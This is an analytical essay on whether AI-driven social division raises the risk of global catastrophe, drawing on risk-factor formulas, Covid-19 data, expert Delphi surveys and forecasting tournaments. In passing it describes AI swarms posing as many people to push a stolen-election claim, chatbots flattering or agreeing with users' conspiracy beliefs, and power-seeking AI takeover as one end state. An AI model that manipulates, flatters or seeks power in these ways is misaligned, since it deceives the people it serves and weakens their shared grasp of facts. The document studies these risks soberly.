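Some barriers slow the spread of a breakdown along several routes at once. Language used to be a strong one, but machine translation has weakened it. A translated story can still fail because readers don't recognise the people or the grievance in it, which may be one reason why the French agency's fake news network drew so little response.

Rival platforms also limit the harm from any one company's mistake. China, with 1.4 billion people, blocks ChatGPT, X and Facebook, so a fault in one of them would not reach most people there. Models differ in how readily they promote conspiracy theories, but rival companies' models are trained on much of the same text, so propaganda planted on the web could affect several at once.

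Local politics seems to limit unrest more than any other factor. The social network VK affected hate crime more in some Russian cities than in others, which suggests as much. Such local differences make it unlikely that one feed or chatbot would cause the same crisis in a hundred countries. They offer less protection when the countries share a real problem, such as a deep recession, that gives people everywhere a reason to be angry.

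Institutions can also recover after a failure. Brazilian police cleared the government buildings within hours in January 2023, the elected president stayed in office, and in 2025 the supreme court sentenced Bolsonaro to more than 27 years in prison for plotting a coup. Such recoveries are common enough that a riot, or even an attempted coup, is weak evidence of a coming collapse. Recovery requires time, and judges, officials and soldiers who still do their jobs. Avin and colleagues warn that ordinary disaster response is inadequate where there is little time to react and no second chance. A nuclear war, for example, could be over in an afternoon, before any court could act.

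## Division as a cause of failure against other dangers

The indirect argument, that division raises the risk of catastrophe by weakening the response to other dangers, has three premises:

1. AI systems make societies more divided, or less able to agree on facts.
2. Divided societies are worse at preventing or handling other dangers.
3. The difference is large enough to add noticeably to the risk of a global catastrophe.

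Experiments on feeds and chatbots give the first premise modest support. The second has real-world evidence behind it, most of it from the Covid-19 pandemic. The third depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

### Measuring a risk factor

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the idea of a risk factor a precise form in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk. He asked how far the total risk would fall if the factor were at its lowest achievable level:

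contribution of a factor = Pr(catastrophe, factor at its present level) − Pr(catastrophe, factor at its minimum)

"Pr" stands for probability. Ord had existential catastrophes in mind, but the same subtraction works for global ones. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he guessed that ruling out war between great powers would remove about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century. He put the total risk at one in six, so the threat of such a war contributes about one in 60. That is far more than asteroids contribute, although an asteroid could destroy humanity directly and most wars could not.

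A small effect of division on several dangers can matter more than one direct threat. In an example with invented figures, division makes each of five dangers a tenth more likely to become a global catastrophe this century.

| Danger | Chance without division | Chance with division |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 3% | 3.3% |
| Natural pandemic | 2% | 2.2% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 5.5% |
| Failure of the food supply | 2% | 2.2% |
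| Accident with advanced AI | 4% | 4.4% |
| At least one of them, if independent | 15.0% | 16.4% |

If division makes each of the other dangers 10% more likely, it adds 1.4 percentage points to the risk of a global catastrophe. If there were also a 0.5% chance that division caused a catastrophe directly, its indirect contribution would be nearly three times as large. But if each danger became only 1% more likely, division would add 0.14 points indirectly, which is less than the direct risk. The two are equal when the increase is about 3.5%, and nobody knows whether the real increase is larger or smaller.

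Division could also do harm after a catastrophe has begun, by making recovery less likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of avoiding an existential one afterwards. Leaving aside existential outcomes that need no earlier disaster, its formula is:

existential risk = chance of a catastrophe × (1 − chance of avoiding an existential outcome)

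If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and, once it happens, a 5% chance of leading to an existential outcome, the existential risk is 0.5%. If division raises those figures to 11% and 6%, the risk becomes 0.66%, about a third higher.

Ord is sceptical of arguments that require two rare disasters to coincide. Two independent events with a 1% chance each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening. This objection applies less to division because it is already a lasting condition in many countries, so any pandemic will strike some societies that are bitterly divided.

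### Epistemic security

Agreement about facts matters most in a crisis, when many people have to act at once. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) used the term epistemic security for a society's ability to protect the processes by which people produce reliable information, pass it on, find it and judge whether to believe it.

When a new virus appears, scientists have to work out how it spreads, officials and journalists have to explain the findings, and the public has to tell their advice apart from rumours. AI could interfere at several points. A ranking algorithm could show people a quarrel about the health agency's advice instead of the advice itself. A chatbot could agree with a frightened user that the vaccine is a plot, and a swarm of fake accounts run by AI could make it look as if all the user's neighbours had refused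 it. Failure at one point may be enough to undermine the response, since an accurate test is of little use if half the public thinks laboratories invent the results.

Epistemic security is different from agreement. A public that believed everything its government announced would be easy to coordinate, but nobody would correct the government's mistakes.

Seger and colleagues describe several trends that weaken epistemic security. Competition for attention rewards people who sacrifice truth to get noticed, insular communities reject information that challenges their views, and new technologies make it harder to judge whether a source is trustworthy. The team worked through invented crises in a series of workshops, which can expose weak points but cannot show how often they would cause a failure. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), a later report for the think tank Demos,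 adds realistic fake content and falling trust in governments and the news media to these concerns.

### Four accounts of how AI could weaken a society

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, treat persuasion as a form of malicious use. They worry that someone could send personalised disinformation to millions of people through chatbots that those people regard as friends. In the extreme case, the AI systems people used most would determine almost everything they believed. People would suspect that any outside information was a sophisticated lie, retreat into ideological enclaves, and find it hard to cooperate on anything, including existential risks. The paper also describes a nearly opposite outcome, in which a few governments or companies control the AI that everyone trusts. Such a society might respond quickly to a pandemic, but only if the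 people in control wanted it to know the truth.

Experiments support only part of this account. Chatbots change people's opinions, but most of the change soon fades, and personalisation adds very little to it. No experiment has tested the effect of years of conversation with a trusted AI friend.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI systems already in use could make known dangers worse, even without a malicious user. If social media polarises voters, their representatives may refuse to compromise, and parliaments will struggle to pass laws against any serious danger. If it misinforms voters, they may not do their part, such as getting vaccinated.

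Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect the effect to be strongest where the public's behaviour changes how bad a disaster becomes. This fits pandemics and climate change. They also include nuclear war, but they discuss it in terms of arms races and cyberattacks, not public beliefs. For asteroids and supervolcanoes, they expect little effect beyond a general weakening of politics. Their diagram shows causal links but doesn't estimate how strong they are. They also rely on the idea that algorithms enclose people in filter bubbles, and later experiments have weakened the case for it.

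*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that it would happen through one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions would weaken society until a triggering event, which may itself be modest, causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

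She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It unfolds like this:

1. By 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Rival blocs have split the world economy, and deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible.
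2. An AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents.
3. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. People protest and riot.
4. Years of disinformation have left people distrustful, which widens the unrest and slows attempts to restore order.
5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Division helps explain why the blackout in this story leads to a collapse instead of a few terrible weeks, though it does not cause the blackout itself. The least convincing step is the last, from war to an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived the fall of many civilisations. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Yet world output was back above its 2019 level by 2021. International connections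 spread the virus, but they also helped scientists share its genetic sequence and companies distribute vaccines.

A polycrisis is a set of crises whose interaction does more harm than the sum of each alone. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, builds his account from three claims:

- HARMS: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment.
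- INTERACTION: together, they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- CATASTROPHE: the combined damage will cause, or amount to, an existential catastrophe.

In a hypothetical example of INTERACTION, a cyberattack on a water company might do 10 units of harm on its own, and a wave of false rumours 5. If the rumours persuade people to ignore a warning that the water is unsafe, the two together might do 40 units instead of 15.

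Disinformation appears at all three stages of Bales's account. Under HARMS it is a type of misuse, although Bales notes that campaigns have plausibly had little effect on elections so far. Under INTERACTION it leaves people ignorant or distrustful, so they cannot agree on what is wrong or what to do. He lists three other ways AI could reduce a society's capacity to respond. Inequality could cause unrest, repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, and wealthy people could protect themselves and lose interest in solving the problem. These effects may reinforce one another, for example if people who feel left behind are more willing to believe disinformation.

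Under CATASTROPHE, Bales describes three possible end states: extreme concentration of power, a gradual loss of human control as competing groups hand decisions to AI, and a takeover by AI systems that seek power. Disinformation contributes most directly to the concentration of power, because institutions that can't coordinate will struggle to stop a few people, companies or states from taking over. It contributes less directly to the other two. A society that can no longer agree on facts is less likely to notice that it is losing control, or to organise resistance to a takeover. Bales mentions greater vulnerability to pandemics and nuclear war, which is central to the indirect argument, only in a footnote.

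| Account | AI involved | What division does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Persuasive AI in the wrong hands | Removes the shared facts that cooperation requires | People cannot act together, or a few control what they believe |
| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | Systems already in use | Obstructs lawmaking and public cooperation | Known dangers become more likely or more severe |
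| Kasirzadeh | Many systems over many years | Weakens society before a shock and slows repair after it | Unrecoverable collapse |
| Bales | More capable AI in wide use | Weakens the response to AI's other harms | Concentrated power, loss of control or AI takeover |

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's account is the easiest to test, because it concerns existing technology and familiar dangers. They named pandemics as an example, and there is unusually good data on one pandemic, Covid-19.

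### Covid-19 as a test

Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz (2023) linked death records in Florida and Ohio to voter registrations from 2017. They studied 538,159 deaths and compared Republicans with Democrats of similar age in the same counties. They measured the excess death rate, which is the number of deaths above the expected level as a percentage of that level. If 100 deaths are expected in a group, based on earlier years, and 120 occur, the rate is 20%.

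Before all adults could get a vaccine, Republicans and Democrats had about the same excess death rate. The Republican rate was 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. From May 2021, when every adult was eligible, the Republican rate was 7.7 points higher (95% interval 6.0 to 9.3), or 43% higher in relative terms. This implies excess death rates of roughly 26% for Republicans and 18% for Democrats.

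The timing and the larger gap in counties where fewer people were vaccinated suggest that vaccination was the main reason. However, the records did not include who had been vaccinated, and most of the difference came from Ohio. Party registration is also a poor measure of hostility. A Republican might have refused the vaccine because she distrusted drug companies, without disliking Democrats.

Comparisons between countries also suggest that trust matters. Thomas Bollyky and his colleagues (2022) examined COVID-19 infections in 177 countries up to September 2021. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections, but countries that had scored well on official measures of pandemic preparedness did not. The researchers calculated that, if these links were causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections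 worldwide by 13%. Doing the same for trust in other people would have reduced them by 40%.

If deaths had also fallen by 40%, about 8 million of perhaps 20 million would have been avoided, not far below Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold of 10 million. This estimate is the best available evidence that a weakened society could turn a serious disaster into a global catastrophe. The evidence is fragile, though, because trusting countries tend to have other advantages that may explain some of the benefit, such as honest officials and sick pay that lets people stay at home.

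Division damaged some parts of the response to COVID-19 more than others. The United States was already deeply polarised in 2020, yet its government and drug companies helped to produce effective vaccines within a year. That required thousands of scientists, officials and trial volunteers to cooperate, whereas vaccinating the country required the cooperation of hundreds of millions of people. Division may therefore matter less for a danger that a few experts can handle, such as an approaching asteroid.

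### How much of the damage came from AI

Chatbots did not cause the gap between Republicans and Democrats, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eleven months after the period that Wallace and his colleagues studied. Ranking algorithms could have contributed, but so could politicians, television presenters, churches and friends. *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, reports that false claims about cures, face coverings and the origins of the virus made it harder to coordinate the public. This covers misinformation from every source, including people who had never used social media.

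Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) came closer to measuring the role of one platform. They combined experiments on persuasion with data on which vaccine stories Americans saw on Facebook in early 2021. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged stories that raised doubts about vaccines lowered it by 2.3 points, 46 times as much, mainly because far more people saw them. Many of the unflagged stories came from mainstream newspapers, including true reports of a death soon after a vaccination that did not establish whether the vaccine was responsible. Removing false posts would have left most of these stories in place. The estimate also includes stories shared by friends as well as those promoted by the algorithm.

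The experiments on ranking give a rough estimate of AI's share of division. In recent surveys, Americans have rated their own party about 50 degrees warmer than the other. Alternative feeds narrowed that gap by 1.5 degrees, or 3%. If division does damage in proportion to the gap, ranking would account for 3% of the 1.4 percentage points in the invented example, or about 0.04 points. The true share could be larger, because nobody has tested a change to everyone's feed at once, and chatbots now contribute too. But anyone who considers AI-driven division a major risk factor has to expect its effects to grow well beyond what experiments on feeds have found.

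### Is everything a risk factor?

Ord's formula applies to almost anything. Better schools would probably help a country to handle a crisis, so bad schools are a risk factor, and so are corruption and slow transport. Ord warned 80,000 Hours that this breadth made the concept dangerous, because people might use it to justify working on causes that already have plenty of support, while neglecting specific threats that few others study. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* also defines the opposite, a security factor, as something that makes an existential catastrophe less likely.

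*A critique of The Precipice*, an essay by four members of the effective altruism movement, makes the related complaint that Ord offers several ways to judge which risks matter most but no clear method for combining them, so people can emphasise whichever favours the conclusion they already held. The formula prevents this in principle because it requires a number, but nobody has a reliable number for division.

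The contributions of different factors also overlap. Suppose corruption makes people distrust the government, and the distrust makes them refuse a vaccine. Ending either the corruption or the distrust would prevent the same deaths, so adding the two contributions would count those deaths twice.

Such conditions are still worth studying. Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise research on existential risk for simplistic models that concentrate on threats, and recommend learning from work on ordinary disasters. Engineers who want to reduce deaths from earthquakes look at weak buildings as well as fault lines, and can say which walls will fall. A claim that division is a risk factor is more persuasive when it is equally specific about who would act differently and what harm would follow. Researchers can be fairly specific about vaccination in a pandemic, but mostly not about nuclear war, because so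 few people make the decisions.

### Repair, unity and offsetting benefits

Damage often leads people to repair it. After a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in December 2014, California stopped letting parents cite personal beliefs to refuse school vaccinations. The share of children starting school with all their required vaccinations rose from 90.4% in 2014–15 to 95.6% two years later, so the outbreak left the state safer from measles than before.

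Whether small harms accumulate depends on whether repair increases as damage grows. Two hypothetical societies each start with 100 points of resilience. AI-related harms remove five points from each society every year, and a major shock will cause a collapse if resilience is below 40. The first society repairs three points every year, regardless of how much damage has accumulated. The second repairs a tenth of its accumulated damage each year.

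| Resilience after | Fixed repair | Repair that grows with the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 80 | 67 |
| 20 years | 60 | 56 |
| 40 years | 20 | 51 |

The society with fixed repair looks healthier for two decades but then becomes too weak to survive a shock, while the other levels off at 50 and stays safe. An early decline in trust or stability is therefore poor evidence of where a society is heading. If AI also reduced people's ability to make repairs, as Bales fears, the second society could become too weak as well.

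Shocks can also unite people. George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51% to 90% within two weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Damien Bol and his colleagues (2021) surveyed people in 15 western European countries in March and April 2020, and found that lockdowns increased trust in government and satisfaction with democracy. Such effects usually fade, and a long crisis gives people time to quarrel over it. A foreign attack may also unite a country more reliably than a blackout or a virus of uncertain origin, for which citizens can blame one another. AI could influence whom they blame.

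Bales leaves out most stabilising effects because he wants to examine how things could go badly wrong, much as NASA studies how a space mission could fail. He acknowledges that a dramatic AI accident might lead to regulation that prevents other harms, and that AI might strengthen defences against cyberattacks. Leaving such effects out is a sensible way to find dangers, but it cannot show how likely they are. In the invented example of five dangers, division raised the total risk from 15.0% to 16.4%. If AI also halved the risk from engineered pandemics by helping scientists develop vaccines faster, the total would fall back to 15.0%. Chatbots can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories, so AI might lessen some of the division it causes.

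### What would count against accumulation

The accumulative hypothesis is hard to disprove as it stands. Kasirzadeh leaves it to future research to determine how much damage a society can absorb before it reaches a critical threshold. Without that threshold, a supporter can respond to any year without a collapse by saying that it is still to come. She proposes monitoring for early warnings and using computer simulations to refine the hypothesis, but a simulation's reliability will depend on its assumptions about how societies repair damage.

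Recovery times offer a better test. Marten Scheffer and his colleagues (2009) described how ecosystems and other complex systems often recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. If AI is wearing societies down in this way, those that use it most should take longer and longer to recover from shocks of similar size. Researchers could measure how long trust in election officials takes to recover after a false rumour, or vaccination rates after a scare.

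If AI use keeps growing over the next 15 years but recovery times don't get longer, and countries that use AI heavily handle crises as well as others that began with similar levels of trust, that would be strong evidence against the accumulative view. Another pandemic in which people's politics predicted their chance of dying would be weaker evidence for it than it might seem, because the same thing happened in Ohio before ChatGPT was released.

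## How experts estimate the risk

Any figure for how much AI-driven division adds to the risk of a global catastrophe rests on judgement. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts, who on average gave a 12.8% chance that false information from AI would do catastrophic harm within five years. Experiments on social media feeds have found small effects, and covert campaigns have reached few people, which would suggest a much lower figure. The definition of catastrophic harm that the experts had to use partly explains the gap.

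### The Delphi study

A Delphi study asks the same people the same questions several times and shows them one another's anonymous answers between rounds. In September 2025 the experts gave estimates and, if they wished, reasons. In October they saw the spread of the group's answers, read other people's reasons, and could change their own estimates. They repeated this in November, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to famous colleagues, and repeating the questions clears up misunderstandings. But answers are no longer independent once people have seen each other's, so agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than agreement in the first would have been.

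The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks. For each one, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers kept the second description short on purpose, so one expert may have imagined much stronger policies than another.

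None of the 24 risks is extremism or social division. These three come closest:

| Risk | What it covers | Mean severity, business as usual (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe with mitigations | Experts who named it a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information | AI that spreads false claims inadvertently | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | 21.6% or fewer |
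| Loss of consensus reality | Personalised AI misinformation that creates filter bubbles | 3.44 or less | At least 5% | 5–10% | 21.6% |
| Disinformation and influence | Deliberate use of AI for propaganda, surveillance or censorship | 3.44 or less | At least 5% | 5–10% | 22.1% |

For the last column, each expert could choose up to three of the 24 risks. If they had all picked three at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen each risk. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality therefore worried the experts more than most risks did, though only a little over one in five chose each. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%.

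The 12.8% estimate covers mistakes, such as a chatbot inventing a medical fact, but not deliberate deception, so it does not measure the danger from division. The risk called "loss of consensus reality" is closer to the subject, but its definition assumes that AI traps people in filter bubbles, and the experimental evidence for that is weak. Extremist material falls under a separate risk, "toxic content", and AI's ability to persuade falls under "dangerous capabilities". Adding up the figures for all these risks would not help, because a single riot could be counted under several of them.

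### What counts as catastrophic

The experts worked from a table that described each level of harm in ten areas. Four of the areas matter most here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harmful content | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Hate speech or false stories that affect thousands | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Harassment or incitement to violence that affects thousands | Systematic voter suppression |
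| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Mass radicalisation, unrest across a country | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Breakdown of a society, as in a civil war, or of truth and trust worldwide | Global collapse of democracy, or permanent authoritarian rule |

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts that if an event could do several kinds of harm, they should use the highest level that applied. Sierra Leone's civil war of 1991–2002, which killed at least 50,000 people, is severe by its death toll but rated catastrophic because it was a civil war. Mass radicalisation is rated one level below catastrophic unless it leads to something worse.

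Suppose an expert thinks about the worst that AI-driven division might do by 2030 and allocates the points like this:

| Worst outcome (invented figures) | Points | Level on the study's scale | Level by deaths alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and false stories, nobody killed | 30 | Minor | Minor |
| Attacks that kill dozens | 35 | Substantial | Substantial |
| Mass radicalisation and unrest, with thousands of deaths | 24 | Severe | Severe |
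| A civil war with 50,000 deaths | 8 | Catastrophic | Severe |
| A civil war with 2 million deaths | 2.5 | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| A war with more than 10 million deaths | 0.5 | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |

With the same beliefs about the world, this expert would give different chances of catastrophe under different definitions. The chance is 11% on the study's scale and 3% judged by deaths alone. It would have been 35% if the researchers had put mass radicalisation in the top level, and 0.5% if they had required 10 million deaths.

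Mean severity moves much less. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that it is an average of the levels, weighted by the points:

mean severity = (2 × 0.30) + (3 × 0.35) + (4 × 0.24) + (5 × 0.11) = 3.16

Judging the smaller civil war by its deaths lowers the mean only to 3.08 but cuts the chance of catastrophe by almost three-quarters. In the real results, too, false information and dangerous capabilities had nearly the same mean severity (3.44 and 3.49), but the experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of catastrophe and dangerous capabilities 21.5%. A mean near 3.5 is therefore a poor guide to the worst outcomes, which are the ones that matter for global catastrophic risk.

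Financial losses can reach the top level even more easily. The threshold is $100 billion, a hundredth of the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Cirkovic used, and losses can build up over the whole five years. One expert commenting on false information treated losses of $20 billion a year, less than 0.02% of world output, as catastrophic. This expert had scams in mind, although the study treated fraud as a separate risk. Saeri's team first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after people who tested the survey pointed out that some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

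Each expert gave one figure for catastrophe from a given risk, covering all kinds of harm. The 12.8% may therefore reflect mostly expensive fraud or mostly civil wars, and the two can't be separated. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the severity levels may not match across the ten areas of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. "Catastrophic" in this study includes a single country's civil war and a costly wave of scams, both of which can fall far short of a global catastrophe.

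### Who gave the estimates

The experts specialise in AI risk, and most have no record as forecasters. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with proven forecasting skill did. The team also expects some self-selection, because people who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer for a survey about its dangers. It invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. Others volunteered through a public form. Experts rated severity only for the risks they claimed to know about, which may be the ones that worry them most. At most 71 people rated the severity of false information.

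Averages can also hide how much a group disagrees. If eight out of ten experts gave a 2% chance of catastrophe and the other two gave 56%, the mean would be 12.8%, the same as the study's figure for false information, even though most of the experts thought catastrophe very unlikely. The study's experts did disagree most about catastrophic outcomes. The 95% confidence interval for false information, 8.9% to 18.1%, shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't account for the possibility that such experts are too pessimistic as a group.

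The survey question also left unclear whether to count all the harm from a risk or only the difference from a world without AI. Participants estimated how likely each level of harm was, not how much AI raised that likelihood. One participant pointed out this ambiguity when commenting on biased AI decisions. Another, writing about the loss of consensus reality, listed the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths from disagreements over Covid-19. An expert who counts all of that damage will easily reach the top level of harm, but will not have estimated how much AI adds.

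Some participants were sceptical. One thought extra misinformation could do only so much harm, because people take in a limited amount of news and already believe falsehoods from mainstream sources. Another, whose view was close to the indirect argument, thought toxic content was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years unless something else also went wrong, such as a widespread collapse of institutions.

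The study's main result is that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. If the 18 risks were independent and exactly 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If all 18 could only happen together, it would be 10%. The experts did not estimate how much the risks overlap, and the researchers warn against drawing any conclusion about the total risk.

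### Lower numbers from forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier contests) and specialists in particular dangers estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

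| Source | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | False information from AI causes more than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or an equivalent harm | 2030 | 12.8% (mean) |
| 2022 tournament, specialists | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.35% (median) |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.01% (median) |
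| 2022 tournament, specialists | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

The higher threshold could explain most of the gap. It is about 800 million deaths, 800 times the Delphi study's threshold. If the heavy-tailed formula for mass violence applies with an α of 1, dividing 12.8% by 800 gives 0.016%, close to the superforecasters' answer. With an α of 0.5, the result is 0.45%, slightly above the specialists' answer. Two groups can therefore give figures a thousand times apart without disagreeing much about the underlying risk. This is only a rough check, since the 12.8% includes financial and political harm as well as deaths.

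Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. An estimate of 1.3% would meet that standard, and so would one of 12.8%. The Metaculus question they cite is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, so its threshold is far lower than theirs for deaths and higher for financial losses.

Superforecasters can be wrong too. In the 2022 tournament, both they and the specialists underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. This doesn't prove that superforecasters also underestimate the risk of catastrophe, since an AI that can solve hard mathematics problems can't necessarily start a civil war, but their low estimates may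 rest on outdated expectations about AI.

More discussion may not resolve the disagreement about AI risk. Josh Rosenberg and his colleagues had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics examine each other's arguments for about eight weeks. At the end, the typical worried participant still gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the typical sceptic gave 0.12%.

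The 2022 tournament had no separate question on polarisation, conspiracy belief or political violence caused by AI. The totals in the table in principle cover every way AI might kill a tenth of humanity, including these, so the forecasters' estimate for division alone would have to be lower.

### Cremer and Kemp's objections

Cremer and Kemp argue that definitions of existential risk based on humanity's lost potential contain a view about which futures are good, and that this view comes largely from a small group with unusual values. Someone who doesn't share those values may disagree about which events count as existential risks before estimating how likely they are. Cremer and Kemp would rather keep the study of how people might die out separate from the ethics of why it would be bad. They also distrust precise-looking probabilities that rest on the subjective opinions of a few researchers.

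Parts of their criticism apply to the Delphi study. The researchers had to decide how many deaths to treat as equivalent to a global collapse of democracy, a judgment that evidence cannot settle. They adapted earlier scales and tested the result on six experts. The panel was also geographically narrow. Of the 211 participants whose region is known, 167 were in North America or Europe, three were in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were in Africa, so few were from the regions with most of the recent civil wars.

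The study otherwise provides the transparency that critics of opaque numbers ask for. Its definitions, its data and many of the experts' reasons are public, so a reader who thinks a civil war belongs on a lower level can at least see the problem. Refusing to estimate also has a drawback, because a government with a limited budget will still rank the dangers and may do so based on recent news.

These estimates are hard to prove wrong. The experts gave an 87% chance that false information would not cause a catastrophe by September 2030, so the absence of one would not show that they had overestimated the risk. If there is a civil war somewhere, people will argue about whether AI caused it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The frameworks it cites include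 American guidelines on dam safety. Dam engineers can draw on records of many dams, including some that failed, but there is no comparable record of AI causing catastrophic social division.

### Tracing a pathway without a total

Some researchers analyze how a catastrophe would have to happen rather than give an overall probability. Chin breaks each risk into a hazard (a potential source of harm, often something a model can do), an event that releases it, and the consequences. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass death. Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions that help determine which safeguards are suitable, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether it results from the AI succeeding or failing at something. Chin defines catastrophe loosely, as several million deaths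 or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. Social division might meet the second criterion even if few people died.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) sets a stricter standard of proof, requiring separate evidence for each of the six steps in its main sequence: a hazardous use or failure of AI, harm in the real world, the spread of that harm, failed attempts to stop it, a catastrophe for civilisation and a failure to recover. For example, the experiment in which chatbots changed the opinions of almost 77,000 British adults is strong evidence about persuasion, but it is no evidence that persuaded people will fight, that a war will spread or that humanity will fail to recover. The paper gives no probability of extinction because there is too little evidence for most of the later steps.

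It also describes a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

gap = consequential abilities of AI − society's capacity to understand, monitor and stop it

Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap. The idea is still useful for specific threats such as AI swarms. If fake personas become more convincing faster than platforms learn to detect them, the gap is growing. Even a constant gap could be dangerous if platforms already miss most of the fakes.

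The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also describes the evidence on manipulation without estimating the chance that it ends in catastrophe. It concludes that AI-generated content can change people's beliefs in experiments as effectively as human-written content, and that real-world use of AI for manipulation is documented but not widespread, though it may grow as the technology improves. These findings support manipulation as a mechanism but do not establish whether it would lead to catastrophe. In *Conspiracy theories and misinformation in digital media*, Mahl, Kessler and colleagues (2026) also ran a Delphi study, but they asked a narrower group, 47 scholars and practitioners from 13 countries, to identify problems, likely trends and possible remedies.

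### A disputed election as an example

Chin's method is easy to apply to social division. In a hypothetical case, a candidate narrowly loses an election in a large democracy with nuclear weapons, and the candidate's allies pay for an AI swarm to tell voters that officials rigged the count.

| Part of the pathway | In this scenario | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | AI can argue for a conspiracy theory and pose as many different people | Strong for persuasion in experiments; one commercial group used AI to run about 100 personas |
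| Event | Millions of people come to believe that officials stole the election | Millions of Americans believed this after 2020 without a swarm; no known AI operation has achieved it |
| First consequence | Crowds storm public buildings, and part of the army or police joins them | Crowds did this in Washington and Brasília, but the armed forces did not take their side |
| Second consequence | Civil war | Many cases in poor countries, very few in rich democracies |
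| Global consequence | A collapse in trade, or the use of nuclear weapons | The Soviet Union broke up without a nuclear explosion; evidence on other cases is almost entirely theoretical |

On Chin's dimensions, the harm in this scenario is intentional and comes from AI that performs well. People and AI cause it together, and many agents interact. The pathway is non-linear because each side's reaction provokes the other. The harm reaches people who never saw a fake post. It is also indirect, since the deaths result from a political breakdown and not from the posts. For intentional harm, Chin recommends measures such as detecting and disrupting malicious use. For interacting agents, Chin's suggestions include mapping how they affect one another.

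Some of these safeguards would be useless in a slightly different scenario, where nobody runs a swarm but a popular chatbot flatters millions of users who already suspect fraud. This harm is unintentional and comes from an AI that is less accurate than its makers wanted, so there is no malicious operator to catch. Chin's suggestions for accidents, such as holding companies accountable and investigating the causes of incidents, would be more relevant.

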